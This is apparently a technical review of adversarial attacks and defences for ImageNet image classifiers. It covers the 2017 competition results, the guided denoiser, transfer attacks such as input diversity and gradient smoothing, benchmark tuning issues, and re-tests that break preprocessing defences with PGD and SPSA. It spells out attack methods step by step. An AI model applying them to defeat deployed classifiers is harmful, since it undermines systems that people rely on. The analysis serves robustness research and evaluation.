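IncRes-v2ens was one of the organisers' baseline defences. It ranked first of 70 in the first development round with 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released its weights in a file dated 18 August. Goodfellow (2017) reported in a talk that, by the third development round, all of the top ten entries used ensemble adversarial training at least in part. Most of the final defences built on the released network.

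The release also helped attackers, who could now compute gradients on the network that many defenders were using. In the final, IncRes-v2ens on its own scored 77.3% and ranked 56th. The table compares it with the top five defences and the entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, which is a defence's lowest accuracy under any single attack. Both columns are in per cent.

| Rank | Team or baseline | Average accuracy | Worst case |
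|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (denoiser) | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim (random resizing and padding) | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | erko (median filter) | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | IncRes-v2ens alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

IncRes-v2ens lost 18 points between the first round and the final, mainly because the attacks changed. Its first-round score equals the eventual winner's, but the winner was tested against later attacks, many of them made with the released weights.

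### The denoiser that came first

The winning defence puts a neural network in front of the classifier to remove the perturbation. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained such a network, D, in the obvious way. It predicts the perturbation in an adversarial image, subtracts it, and learns to make the result match the clean image x pixel by pixel:

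$$\hat{x} = x^{adv} - D(x^{adv}), \qquad L_{pixel} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_1$$

D is a U-net, which shrinks the image in stages to capture its overall content and then enlarges it again, with side connections that carry fine detail past the narrow middle. A version without these connections, which had to reconstruct the whole image, reduced Inception v3's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%. With the U-net, it was 75.3%.

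The pixel loss worked as intended but did little for classification. On images made with Inception v3 and an ensemble containing it, at ε = 16, the denoiser cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. Liao and colleagues found that the small remaining perturbation grew through the classifier's layers until, at the top, it was almost as large as without denoising. They call this error amplification.

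Their solution was to measure the error where it does the harm. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) has the same U-net but a different loss:

$$L_{HGD} = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of a late layer l of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Training passes the clean image and the denoised image through the classifier and adjusts D to make the two outputs agree. The layer can be the last convolutional layer or the logits, the class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Neither choice requires image labels.

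These are accuracies in per cent at ε = 16. The denoisers' training also included the attacks in the third column, but none of the training images came from Inception v4.

| Defence | Clean | Images from Inc-v3 and its ensemble | Images from Inc-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 alone | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| With pixel-loss denoiser | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| With HGD, last convolutional layer | 76.1 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
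| With HGD, logits | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Ensemble adversarially trained Inception v3 | 76.9 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

Liao and colleagues call the third column a white-box test, but acknowledge in a footnote that the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser. The table therefore shows only how well HGD resists attacks designed without knowledge of it. Against such attacks, HGD needed only 30,000 clean training images, compared with the 1.2 million used for ensemble adversarial training, and it also worked on classes absent from its training data. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy on the Inception v4 images from 48.6% to 72.7%, almost as much as one trained with the ResNet itself (74.6%).

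The name "denoiser" is slightly misleading, because HGD's output images differ more from the clean originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images do. HGD removes some of the attacker's perturbation and adds another that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. The added perturbation depends on what the denoiser learned from its training attacks, so an unfamiliar attack could well defeat it.

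For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four networks and averaged the networks' logits. Two of the four were ensemble adversarially trained models, including IncRes-v2ens. The training images came from 14 attacks at ε = 16, mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once.

### Preprocessing in front of public weights

The second-placed defence was IncRes-v2ens with random resizing and padding. According to Xie and colleagues' paper on input diversity, the third, by Anil Thomas, applied several transformations, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming. Because these were combined, its score doesn't show how much JPEG compression contributed.

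The fourth-placed defence is the easiest to interpret, because its developer, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, tested the same networks with and without the preprocessing. It replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window and averages the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. The table shows error rates in per cent for one of those networks, IncRes-v2ens, at ε = 16:

| Networks used to make the images | No filter | Median filter |
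|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| Seven undefended networks | 23.8 | 30.6 |
| Four adversarially trained networks, including IncRes-v2ens | 94.4 | 30.6 |
| Nine networks of both kinds, including IncRes-v2ens | 95.0 | 39.4 |

The test was small (the percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 images). The filter gave no protection against adversarial images made using other networks. It helped greatly when the attacker had used the weights of IncRes-v2ens, because it disturbed perturbations closely fitted to them.

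This probably also explains much of the 15 points that random resizing and padding added to IncRes-v2ens in the final. Many attackers had computed their adversarial images on the public network, so even a modest unannounced change to its input could make those attacks fail. The contest did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the change.

### The winning attack

TSAIL, the team behind the denoiser, also won both attack tracks. Its non-targeted attack combined momentum with an ensemble of eight surrogates, whose logits it averaged into one large network:

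$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k f_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k = 1$$

It then ran ten MI-FGSM steps on f. Dong and colleagues reasoned that perturbations that fool several networks are more likely to exploit a weakness those networks share with others. In their experiments, averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. The eight surrogates were four ordinary networks, the three ensemble adversarially trained models, and the older Inc-v3adv, which had a quarter of the weight given to each of the others.

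The attack fooled the 105 defences on 78.2% of images on average. Xie and colleagues list its official results against six of them, in per cent:

| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.3 |
| Inc-v3adv | 94.4 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 93.0 |
| Third place (Anil Thomas) | 43.9 |
| Second place (random resizing and padding) | 43.2 |
| First place (denoiser) | 13.6 |

The first three rates are white-box results because the attacker used those networks as surrogates, so the 93.0% is not evidence of transfer to IncRes-v2ens. The second-placed attack, by Sangxia Huang, is a better test of transfer because he left two of the ensemble adversarially trained models out of his surrogates. At ε = 16, his images fooled the two omitted models, Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, 62.8% and 58.1% of the time, compared with 87.4% for IncRes-v2ens, which he had used as a surrogate.

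Targeted attacks depended even more on guessing the defender's network. TSAIL saw no transfer in this track, so it attacked the public networks that defenders seemed most likely to use, and won with a score of 40.2%. Every targeted attack had at least one defence against which it never succeeded. The winning score therefore largely reflects how many defences used publicly available weights.

### What each scoring rule rewards

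The average gives every attack equal weight, so with 145 attacks, failing on every image against one of them lowers a defence's score by at most 0.7 percentage points. A defence with 97% accuracy against 144 attacks and 0% against the last would average 96.3% and beat one that scored 90% against all of them.

Many of the attacks were also weak. The best baseline in the non-targeted track, single-step FGSM, ranked 44th of 91, so about half of the entries did worse than a method from 2014. At least 54 of the 145 attacks that counted were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues say these were much weaker than the non-targeted ones. The winner's 95.3% therefore measures how well the denoiser handled a typical entry.

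The rule had a similar effect on attackers. Each defence was worth at most 0.95 points, so attackers benefited from targeting whatever most defenders were using. If TSAIL had raised its success against the denoiser from 13.6% to 100%, its score would have risen by only 0.8 points.

After the contest, the organisers also computed each defence's worst case:

$$W(d) = \min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d(a(x_k)) = y_k]$$

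This rule fits the case where an attacker can pick the most effective attack available, and it changes the ranking considerably. The winning denoiser was 86.4% accurate against the attack that did best on average, but only 11.8% accurate against another. Rafael Moraes's entry, which placed 24th, had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 53.6%. It randomly perturbed each image before passing it to IncRes-v2ens.

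*Ensemble Adversarial Training* notes that defences using its method did better in the worst case, but the final results support this only weakly. IncRes-v2ens alone had a worst case of 1.9%, and the winning denoiser, which also used two ensemble adversarially trained networks, had a worst case of 11.8%. The random perturbation must account for most of Moraes's result, and the attackers had not prepared for it.

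A defence's worst accuracy against the submitted attacks is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical systems might achieve reasonable robustness when attackers have no access to them. The averages support this for attackers who choose a method without knowing the defence, but the 11.8% shows how much a lucky choice could reduce accuracy.

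Ranking the attacks by their worst results also changed their order. TSAIL's lowest success rate against any defence was 13.6%, while Huang's was 34.1%, although their averages differed by only half a point. Huang computed gradients on randomly distorted copies of each image, which may have helped against defences that transform their input.

### What later tests took from the contest

The rules required teams to publish their code, so researchers could run the leading defences themselves, and they soon began choosing targets from the final ranking. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), for example, labels three of its targets by their contest ranks: HGD (rank 1), random resizing and padding (rank 2), and Thomas's defence ("NIPS-r3").

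Later papers usually fix ε at 16, the top of the contest's range, whereas the average in the contest was about 10. They also test on the 1,000 development images, which contestants had used to tune their attacks, instead of a secret set. The organisers had collected new images to prevent overfitting, but years of testing on the same 1,000 have brought that risk back.

The ranked defences soon failed against new attacks. Sharma and colleagues describe the follow-up contest, CAAD 2018, which had nearly the same rules but fixed ε at 32. They won both attack tracks. For the non-targeted track, they used a neural network trained in advance to turn clean images into adversarial ones, as the fourth-placed team had done in 2017, and doubled the size of its perturbations. In their tests on the 1,000 development images, it fooled the denoiser every time and random resizing and padding 99.9% of the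 time. The 2017 winner's momentum attack, cut to seven steps to meet a tighter time limit, fooled them 69.9% and 71.5% of the time. These rates can't be compared with those of 2017 because the perturbation budget was larger. The attackers had also again trained on networks that both defences contained.

Another 2018 contest, the NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, let attackers query the defences and use the answers to adjust their images. *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes an attack that came second in the contest's targeted track. It reports, from correspondence with other contestants, that most winning defences used variants of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were absent.

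## Attacks built to transfer to these defences

The 2017 competition gave researchers a ranked list of defences with working code, but its best attacks relied largely on the defenders' public weights. Two attacks from the next two years transferred much better to these defences. Both teams reported success on the defended networks as a main result, and later papers used the same targets.

### Input diversity

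Xie and colleagues, whose random resizing and padding had come second among the competition's defences, used the same operation in an attack. They saw poor transfer as a form of overfitting, which people training networks reduce by randomly altering the training images. Their defence had also shown that a small change in an image's size or position can make an adversarial example harmless. An attacker who applies such changes while computing the perturbation is therefore working with images that are harder to make adversarial.

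At each step, with probability p, the attack resizes the current image to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels and places it at random in a zero border of 330 by 330. Otherwise it leaves the image alone. Writing T(x; p) for the result, the momentum update becomes

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(T(x_t;\, p),\, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(T(x_t;\, p),\, y) \rVert_1}$$

and the rest of MI-FGSM stays the same. At p = 0 the attack is MI-FGSM. It draws one pattern per step, so it needs no more gradients than before. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding transferred best.

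Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, gave some evidence for how this works. They made adversarial images on Inception v3, then shifted, scaled or rotated them and fed them back to the same network. The loss fell sharply for images from the plain iterated attack but changed slowly for images made with input diversity. Perturbations made with input diversity depend less on their exact position on the pixel grid, which should also help them transfer to a network with different filters.

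Xie and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 while attacking six surrogate networks together and testing on a seventh network. As p rose, the attack succeeded more often on the seventh network but less often on the surrogates. Even a small p brought much of the gain in transfer, with little loss of success on the surrogates. Xie and colleagues suggested p = 1 against a target unlike any known network, and a moderate value when the target may resemble one of the surrogates.

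These are their success rates in per cent for images made on a 152-layer ResNet with ε = 15 and p = 0.5. All the networks classified the clean images correctly.

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with input diversity | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (undefended) | 34.4 | 20.8 | 53.8 | 50.1 | 78.9 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 18.2 | 35.2 |
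| Inc-v3ens4 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 29.4 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 6.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 19.0 |

Without momentum, input diversity only raises the iterated attack's success rate to that of single-step FGSM on the defended networks. Combining it with momentum roughly doubles the success rate of MI-FGSM. Attacking six networks at once raised the rates on the three defended networks to 44.6%, 44.5% and 39.4%, but the six surrogates for each target included the other two ensemble adversarially trained models.

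Xie and colleagues also repeated the competition's test with the winning team's eight surrogates. Input diversity raised the momentum attack's average success over six defences from 66.4% to 73.0%. Three of the six targets were themselves surrogates, which the momentum attack alone already fooled about 97% of the time, leaving little room for improvement. On the other three, which were the top three competition entries, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against random resizing and padding. That gain is hardly evidence of transfer, since the attacker had the weights of the network behind the defence and applied almost the same transformation.

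Input diversity doesn't help from every surrogate. Jiang and Chen found that resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is itself robust.

### Smoothing the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) targeted the defended networks directly in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They compared attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the label. In their examples, ordinary networks relied on similar regions, while defended networks relied on different ones. A perturbation fitted to the regions the surrogate relies on might therefore miss those a defended target relies on.

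Their remedy was to compute one perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image. Let T_ij shift an image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, with both running from −k to k, and let w_ij be the weight of each shift. The attack solves

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 shifted copies, and each would need its own gradient at every step. Dong and colleagues reduced this to a single gradient as follows:

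1. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients.
2. Shifting an image only moves its pixels. The effect of a pixel in the original is therefore the effect of the place it moved to. By the chain rule, each term is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same amount:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J \text{ at } T_{ij}(x)\big)$$

3. Assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is almost the same as at the original, so that ∇J at T_ij(x) ≈ ∇J at x.
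4. Every term is now a shifted copy of the same gradient. Adding weighted, shifted copies of one array is a convolution, so

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}(\nabla J(x)) = W * \nabla J(x), \qquad W_{i,j} = w_{-i,-j}$$

The attack therefore computes the ordinary gradient and blurs it with the kernel W before taking its step. Blurring almost cancels the gradient where its sign alternates from one pixel to the next, but preserves it where neighbouring pixels share the same sign. The resulting perturbation has broad patches instead of fine grain.

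Dong and colleagues justified the assumption by arguing that convolutional networks tend to recognise an object wherever it is. They shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels and found that the loss of four ordinary networks changed smoothly. But the derivation requires the gradient, not the loss, to stay the same when the image moves. If a network's loss were exactly the same for every image and its shifted copies, its gradient would move with the image. Step 2 would then move each gradient back to where it started, and the weighted sum would be the original gradient, with no blurring. Translation invariance alone therefore doesn't justify the kernel, and the case for using it rests on how well it works.

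The method works very well on most of the defences. Dong and colleagues used four ordinary networks together (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet) to make adversarial images with ε = 16, then tested the images on eight defences. The table gives error rates in per cent over all 1,000 competition images, and gains in percentage points. Both kinds of input diversity attack include momentum.

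| Defence | MI-FGSM | Input diversity | Input diversity with smoothing | Gain from smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 50.5 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 18.8 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 48.3 | 63.3 | 82.7 | 19.4 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 32.8 | 45.9 | 78.0 | 32.1 |
| HGD, the winning denoiser | 38.6 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 24.9 |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 29.7 |
| JPEG compression | 67.7 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 0.9 |
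| Total variation minimisation | 50.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 | 15.7 |
| Third-placed competition entry | 43.9 | 63.7 | 83.1 | 19.4 |
| Average | 45.6 | 61.9 | 82.0 | 20.1 |

The 82% average was high for an attacker with no access to the defended networks, but it took four surrogates. Images made on Inception v3 alone fooled the eight defences only 41% of the time on average with smoothing and 20% without.

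JPEG compression is the exception. At ε = 16, much of an ordinary perturbation already survives compression, and input diversity without smoothing had reached 82.5%. This left less for smoothing to add, even though JPEG removes fine detail and keeps broad patches.

The table's rates for random resizing and padding are close to those for IncRes-v2ens, the network behind that defence. They are identical for MI-FGSM, and with smoothing and a single surrogate they differ by less than two points for each of the four surrogates. The random layers thus add almost no protection against images made on other networks, just as the median filter added none in the competition's tests. The eight defences are therefore far from independent tests, since at least five of them use one or more of the three ensemble adversarially trained models. An average over the eight gives those models most of the weight.

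### The standard table and what remains of it

Later attack papers kept this layout, with attacks in the rows and defences in the columns. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2020) used the same images, the same four surrogates and six of the eight defences. It left out JPEG compression and total variation minimisation. The first row below gives their results for the smoothed input diversity attack. The second adds the Nesterov attack's modified momentum and its copies of the image at different brightness scales.

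| Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens | HGD | R&P | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed input diversity (TI-DIM) | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| With Nesterov and scaled copies | 87.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Zou's resizing at five scales | 91.2 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| The same with full-length steps | 94.7 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 |

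The attack in the third row enlarges and pads the image to as much as 500 pixels, shrinks it back to its original size, and averages the network's class scores over five such scales. The attack in the last row also moves every pixel by the full ε at each step and clips the result back to the budget. Zou and colleagues found that heavy resizing reduced transfer on its own but increased it when combined with smoothing.

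The three ensemble adversarially trained models were still standard targets in 2026. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) and *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) both report results for all three. Neither paper includes JPEG compression or random resizing and padding. They use newer defences instead, such as DiffPure and randomised smoothing.

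The two preprocessing defences appear less regularly as targets in recent papers. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) tests against both, along with Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports 65.4% success against JPEG compression, but on CIFAR-10, so the figure isn't comparable with the ImageNet results. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses none of the five older targets. Its defences are adversarial training, HGD, randomised smoothing, DiffPure and another purifier called NRP.

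Inc-v3ens3 is a single Inception v3 network, although Liang and colleagues describe it as an ensemble of three. The "ensemble" in its name refers to the sources of its training examples.

### The case for scoring attacks this way

Undefended targets are now too easy for many of the newest attacks. Most of these extend input diversity by averaging gradients over about 20 transformed copies of the image at every step. SIA applies a different random transformation to each block of the image, BSR shuffles and rotates the blocks, and SID combines resizing at several scales with mixing of local regions. PIA, from Liang and colleagues, moves the image's corners at random, as if the camera had changed position. PIA-Mix chooses between PIA and SID for each copy. The table shows their success rates, in per cent, for adversarial images made on a 50-layer ResNet at ε = 16. ViT is an undefended vision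 transformer, and the last column is for a network with ordinary adversarial training.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT | Inc-v3ens3 | IncRes-v2ens | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 99.9 | 96.2 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 23.2 | 41.0 |
| BSR | 99.9 | 95.5 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| SID | 99.9 | 97.9 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 33.2 | 42.2 |
| PIA | 99.9 | 98.1 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 35.8 | 42.4 |
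| PIA-Mix | 99.9 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 39.4 | 43.5 |

On DenseNet-121, each of the five attacks fails on only one image in 1,000, so those results can't be used to rank them. Their scores differ by 3 points on the undefended Inception v3 and by 19 on Inc-v3ens3, which has the same architecture. On the network with ordinary adversarial training, they differ by less than 3 points. The ensemble adversarially trained models fall between the two extremes, so a better attack scores visibly higher on them.

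But the undefended vision transformer separates the attacks just as well. The attacks rank in the same order on it as on Inc-v3ens3, and the success rates on the two models differ by less than two points in every row. Saturation is therefore a reason to use harder targets, but those targets don't have to be defended. Saturation also depends on the surrogate. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), images made on Inception v3 fool six other undefended networks 88% to 95% of the time with the strongest attack and 56% to 68% with the weakest, so these networks can still be used to compare attacks.

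The practical arguments are stronger. The three models' weights have been public since 2017 and have not changed, so anyone can run a new attack on the same targets as earlier researchers. A commercial classifier could change between two papers, making the older test impossible to repeat. Researchers also don't need to query the targets while making the images, which matches the position of an attacker who can't probe the system beforehand. They can make 1,000 images once and try them on every target, which takes little computation.

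Dong and colleagues said they also chose these defences because their developers had presented them as resistant to transferred examples. Attackers with full access had already defeated the defences, so only this resistance remained to be tested. The argument fits ensemble adversarial training best, because Tramèr and colleagues designed it for attackers without access and explicitly gave up on defending against those with access. It fits JPEG compression poorly, because Dziugaite and colleagues had called compression far from a solution in 2016, so defeating it contradicted no strong claim.

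The three models may soon stop being useful as hard targets. In 2020, Zou and colleagues fooled them 89% to 95% of the time using four surrogates. Liu and colleagues report success rates of 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% against them using Inception v3 as the only surrogate. On the same images, the success rate was 43.0% against adversarial training and 47.6% against DiffPure. The three models were once preferred to undefended ones because they were harder to fool, and the same reasoning now partly counts against them.

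### Surrogates that the targets trained against

The usual surrogates in transfer tests include Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, which both supplied adversarial examples for training these models. If the models learned to recognise perturbations from those two networks, the standard table would understate how well an attack transfers from a surrogate that wasn't used in their training.

Xie and colleagues used four surrogates against all three models, so their results allow a rough check. The table gives success rates in per cent for the attack that combines momentum with input diversity.

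| Surrogate | Models that trained on its examples | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | All three | 14.3 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Inception v4 | None | 17.6 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Inc-v3ens4, IncRes-v2ens | 25.1 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| ResNet v2 (152 layers) | None | 35.2 | 29.4 | 19.0 |

Inception v3 is the least successful surrogate in every column, as expected from the overlap. But Inception v4 is only slightly more successful, and it was also slightly more successful against undefended targets.

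Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 allow a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and differ mainly in that only Inc-v3ens4 trained on examples from Inception-ResNet v2. The success rate of attacks from that surrogate is 4.4 points lower on Inc-v3ens4 than on Inc-v3ens3, but for attacks from the 152-layer ResNet, which neither model trained against, it is 5.8 points lower. Any effect should be clearest for FGSM, a single-step attack, since the models trained only on single-step examples. With FGSM, the success rate drops by 1.2 points for Inception-ResNet v2 and 1.4 for the ResNet. Training on a surrogate's examples thus seems to add little protection against that surrogate in particular. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also reported in 2017 that attacks from Inception-ResNet v2 had similar results on both models.

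Training may still have helped against the Inception family. The ResNet surrogate was about 1.3 times as successful as Inception v3 on undefended Inception-ResNet v2 (74.8% against 59.4%), but 2.5 times as successful on Inc-v3ens3. The defence evidently stops images from Inception networks more effectively than images from the large ResNet. But two of the three models also trained on a 50-layer ResNet, so the training sources alone don't fully explain the difference.

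Recent results suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues' SIA images, made on Inception v3, fooled the three models 90.9%, 89.4% and 80.4% of the time. Liang and colleagues' SIA images, made on a 50-layer ResNet, fooled them only 46.0%, 42.3% and 23.2% of the time. The two teams used the same budget and almost the same number of transformed copies, and they got nearly identical rates (48.0% and 47.6%) when both attacked the same undefended vision transformer with images made on Inception v3. The surrogate is therefore the most likely cause of the gap. Inception v3 has the same architecture as two of the targets, which may help modern attacks more than the overlap in training hurts them. Software differences could also contribute, as they did when Jiang and Chen got rates 26 points apart for nominally the same attack.

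Whatever the cause, changing the surrogate can double a score. The overlap therefore matters a great deal when someone quotes "90% on Inc-v3ens3" as the strength of an attack, though it matters little when a table compares attacks from one surrogate, since they all share the same advantage or handicap.

### Tuning to a fixed list

A fixed set of targets makes results comparable, but it also lets researchers adjust an attack until it does well on those targets. An attacker who can't query the target can't adjust an attack this way.

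Dong and colleagues chose their kernel by first testing three shapes on all eight defences, using images made on Inception v3. The average success rate was 29.8% with equal weights for all shifts, 40.0% with weights that fall linearly with distance, and 41.1% with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel. They then varied the width from 1 to 21 pixels and measured success on five of the defences. The rate stopped rising at about 15 pixels, so they used that width for defended targets and 7 for undefended ones.

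They describe the resulting images as "unaware of the defense strategies". This is true of the gradients, which come from ordinary networks, but less true of the settings, because the attacker has to know whether the target is defended to pick the right kernel. Tuning can't explain the main result, though. Even the worst of the three kernels raised the average by 10 points over the unsmoothed attack's 19.7%, and the two best differed by about one point.

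Smaller margins are much less secure. PIA averaged 82.9% against 82.2% for SID in the main comparison, but Liang and colleagues had tuned PIA on the same eight undefended networks. PIA draws from four kinds of transformation, from simple shifts to full changes of perspective. It would have averaged 82.0% with equal probabilities for the four, or 81.8% with a slightly smaller limit on how far the corners can move. Either setting would have put it behind SID. PIA-Mix averaged 85.5%, so its lead is safer.

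Liang and colleagues report tuning results only for undefended targets, so the defended models in their experiments serve as a partly independent check. PIA also beats SID on all three ensemble adversarially trained models, but by only 0.9 to 2.6 points, while PIA-Mix leads by 5 to 7. The experiments use the same 1,000 images throughout, so the check doesn't cover new images.

Cao, Lu and colleagues, in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, did much of their tuning without using the target models. Their attack randomly alters several vision transformers and uses the altered networks as surrogates. To decide how much randomness each surrogate needs, they make adversarial images on it and measure how often those images fool the other surrogates. A search procedure then picks the settings with the highest success rate. This stage used 4,000 images, separate from the 1,000 in the final test. An attacker without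 access to the target could do the same, because the procedure needs only the attacker's own networks and images.

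## Attacks that take the defence into account

An attack may rarely succeed against a defended network because the network is robust, or only because the attack failed to find perturbations that would work. In 2018, two research groups showed that earlier attacks on JPEG compression and on random resizing and padding had mostly missed such perturbations.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, by Uesato and colleagues, separates what a test of a defence should measure from what it does measure. The adversarial risk L(θ) of a network with weights θ is its average loss when every image carries the worst perturbation within the budget, which is what Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training tries to minimise. A test has to estimate it from whatever perturbation δ_A some attack A finds:

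$$\hat{L}(\theta, A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta;\, x+\delta_A,\, y)\big], \qquad \text{obscurity}(\theta, A) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, A) \ge 0$$

A network's obscurity to an attack is its true risk minus the risk measured with that attack. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and every image has a perturbation that causes an error, but the attack finds one for only 25 images in 100. The measured accuracy is then 75% and the measured risk is 0.25, but the true risk is 1, so the obscurity is 0.75.

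A stronger attack raises the estimated risk, and the size of the increase is a lower limit on the obscurity to the weaker attack. If the stronger attack reduces accuracy to zero, the increase equals the obscurity, because the risk can't go any higher.

Räber and colleagues give an extreme example from tests of repeated JPEG compression at ε = 8. A classifier behind 50 rounds of compression kept 67.9% accuracy when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when it computed them through one. They also tried an attack computed through 25 rounds on a classifier with no compression, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 80.6% on clean images to 78.9%. The high scores therefore came from a failing attack, which would have made almost any classifier look robust.

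### What an attack on the bare classifier misses

Researchers often test a preprocessing defence by making adversarial images on the classifier m alone and then passing them through the transformation t to the same classifier. This looks like a severe test, because the attacker has the classifier's exact weights. But the defended model is the combination m(t(x)), which has a different gradient. By the chain rule,

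$$\nabla_x J(m(t(x)),\, y) = D_t(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z J(m(z),\, y)\Big|_{z = t(x)}$$

where D_t(x) describes how each output pixel of the transformation responds to each input pixel. An attack on the bare classifier omits D_t and also takes the gradient at x instead of t(x). It finds perturbations that harm m before the transformation, while the attacker needs ones that harm m after it.

In the earlier JPEG example, with a coefficient of 23 and a quantisation step of 10, compression erased a change of 1.5 but turned a change of 3 into one of 10. An attack on the classifier alone does not take this rounding into account, so it does not favour changes that cross a rounding boundary. Running it for longer may not help, because it converges on the worst image for the classifier without compression.

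Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a test would find adversarial examples if they existed. This question is often easier to answer in advance than whether such examples exist. For example, there is no particular reason to expect an attack that never computes a denoiser's effect to find images that remain adversarial after denoising.

### Re-tests at a small budget

The re-tests of three ImageNet defences used 1,000 randomly chosen images and ε = 2, an eighth of the usual budget in transfer tests. The figures give accuracy as a percentage of all the images, including those misclassified without an attack.

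| Defence | Weaker attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | Images made on the bare classifier | 15 | Gradient-free search | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Gradients from 21 fixed patterns | 36 | Gradients averaged over the randomness | About 1 |
| Guided denoiser (HGD) | Images made on the bare classifier | 75 | Gradients through denoiser and classifier | 0 |

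The denoiser, which won the 2017 competition, is an ordinary neural network, so its gradients are available. An attacker can treat it and the classifier as one larger network and run PGD. The white-box attacks of Liao and colleagues targeted the classifier without the denoiser.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, independently reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0% at ε = 4, again with unmodified PGD. They also made the defended classifier return whatever wrong label they chose, with 100% success.

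JPEG needed a different method because its rounding has no useful derivative. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs alone:

1. Draw n random patterns v₁ to v_n, each with +1 or −1 for every pixel value.
2. Add a small multiple c of each pattern to the image, subtract the same multiple, and run the defended model on both versions.
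3. Average the differences:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F(x + c\,v_i) - F(x - c\,v_i)}{2c}\; v_i$$

4. Move the image against this estimate, return it to the permitted budget, and repeat.

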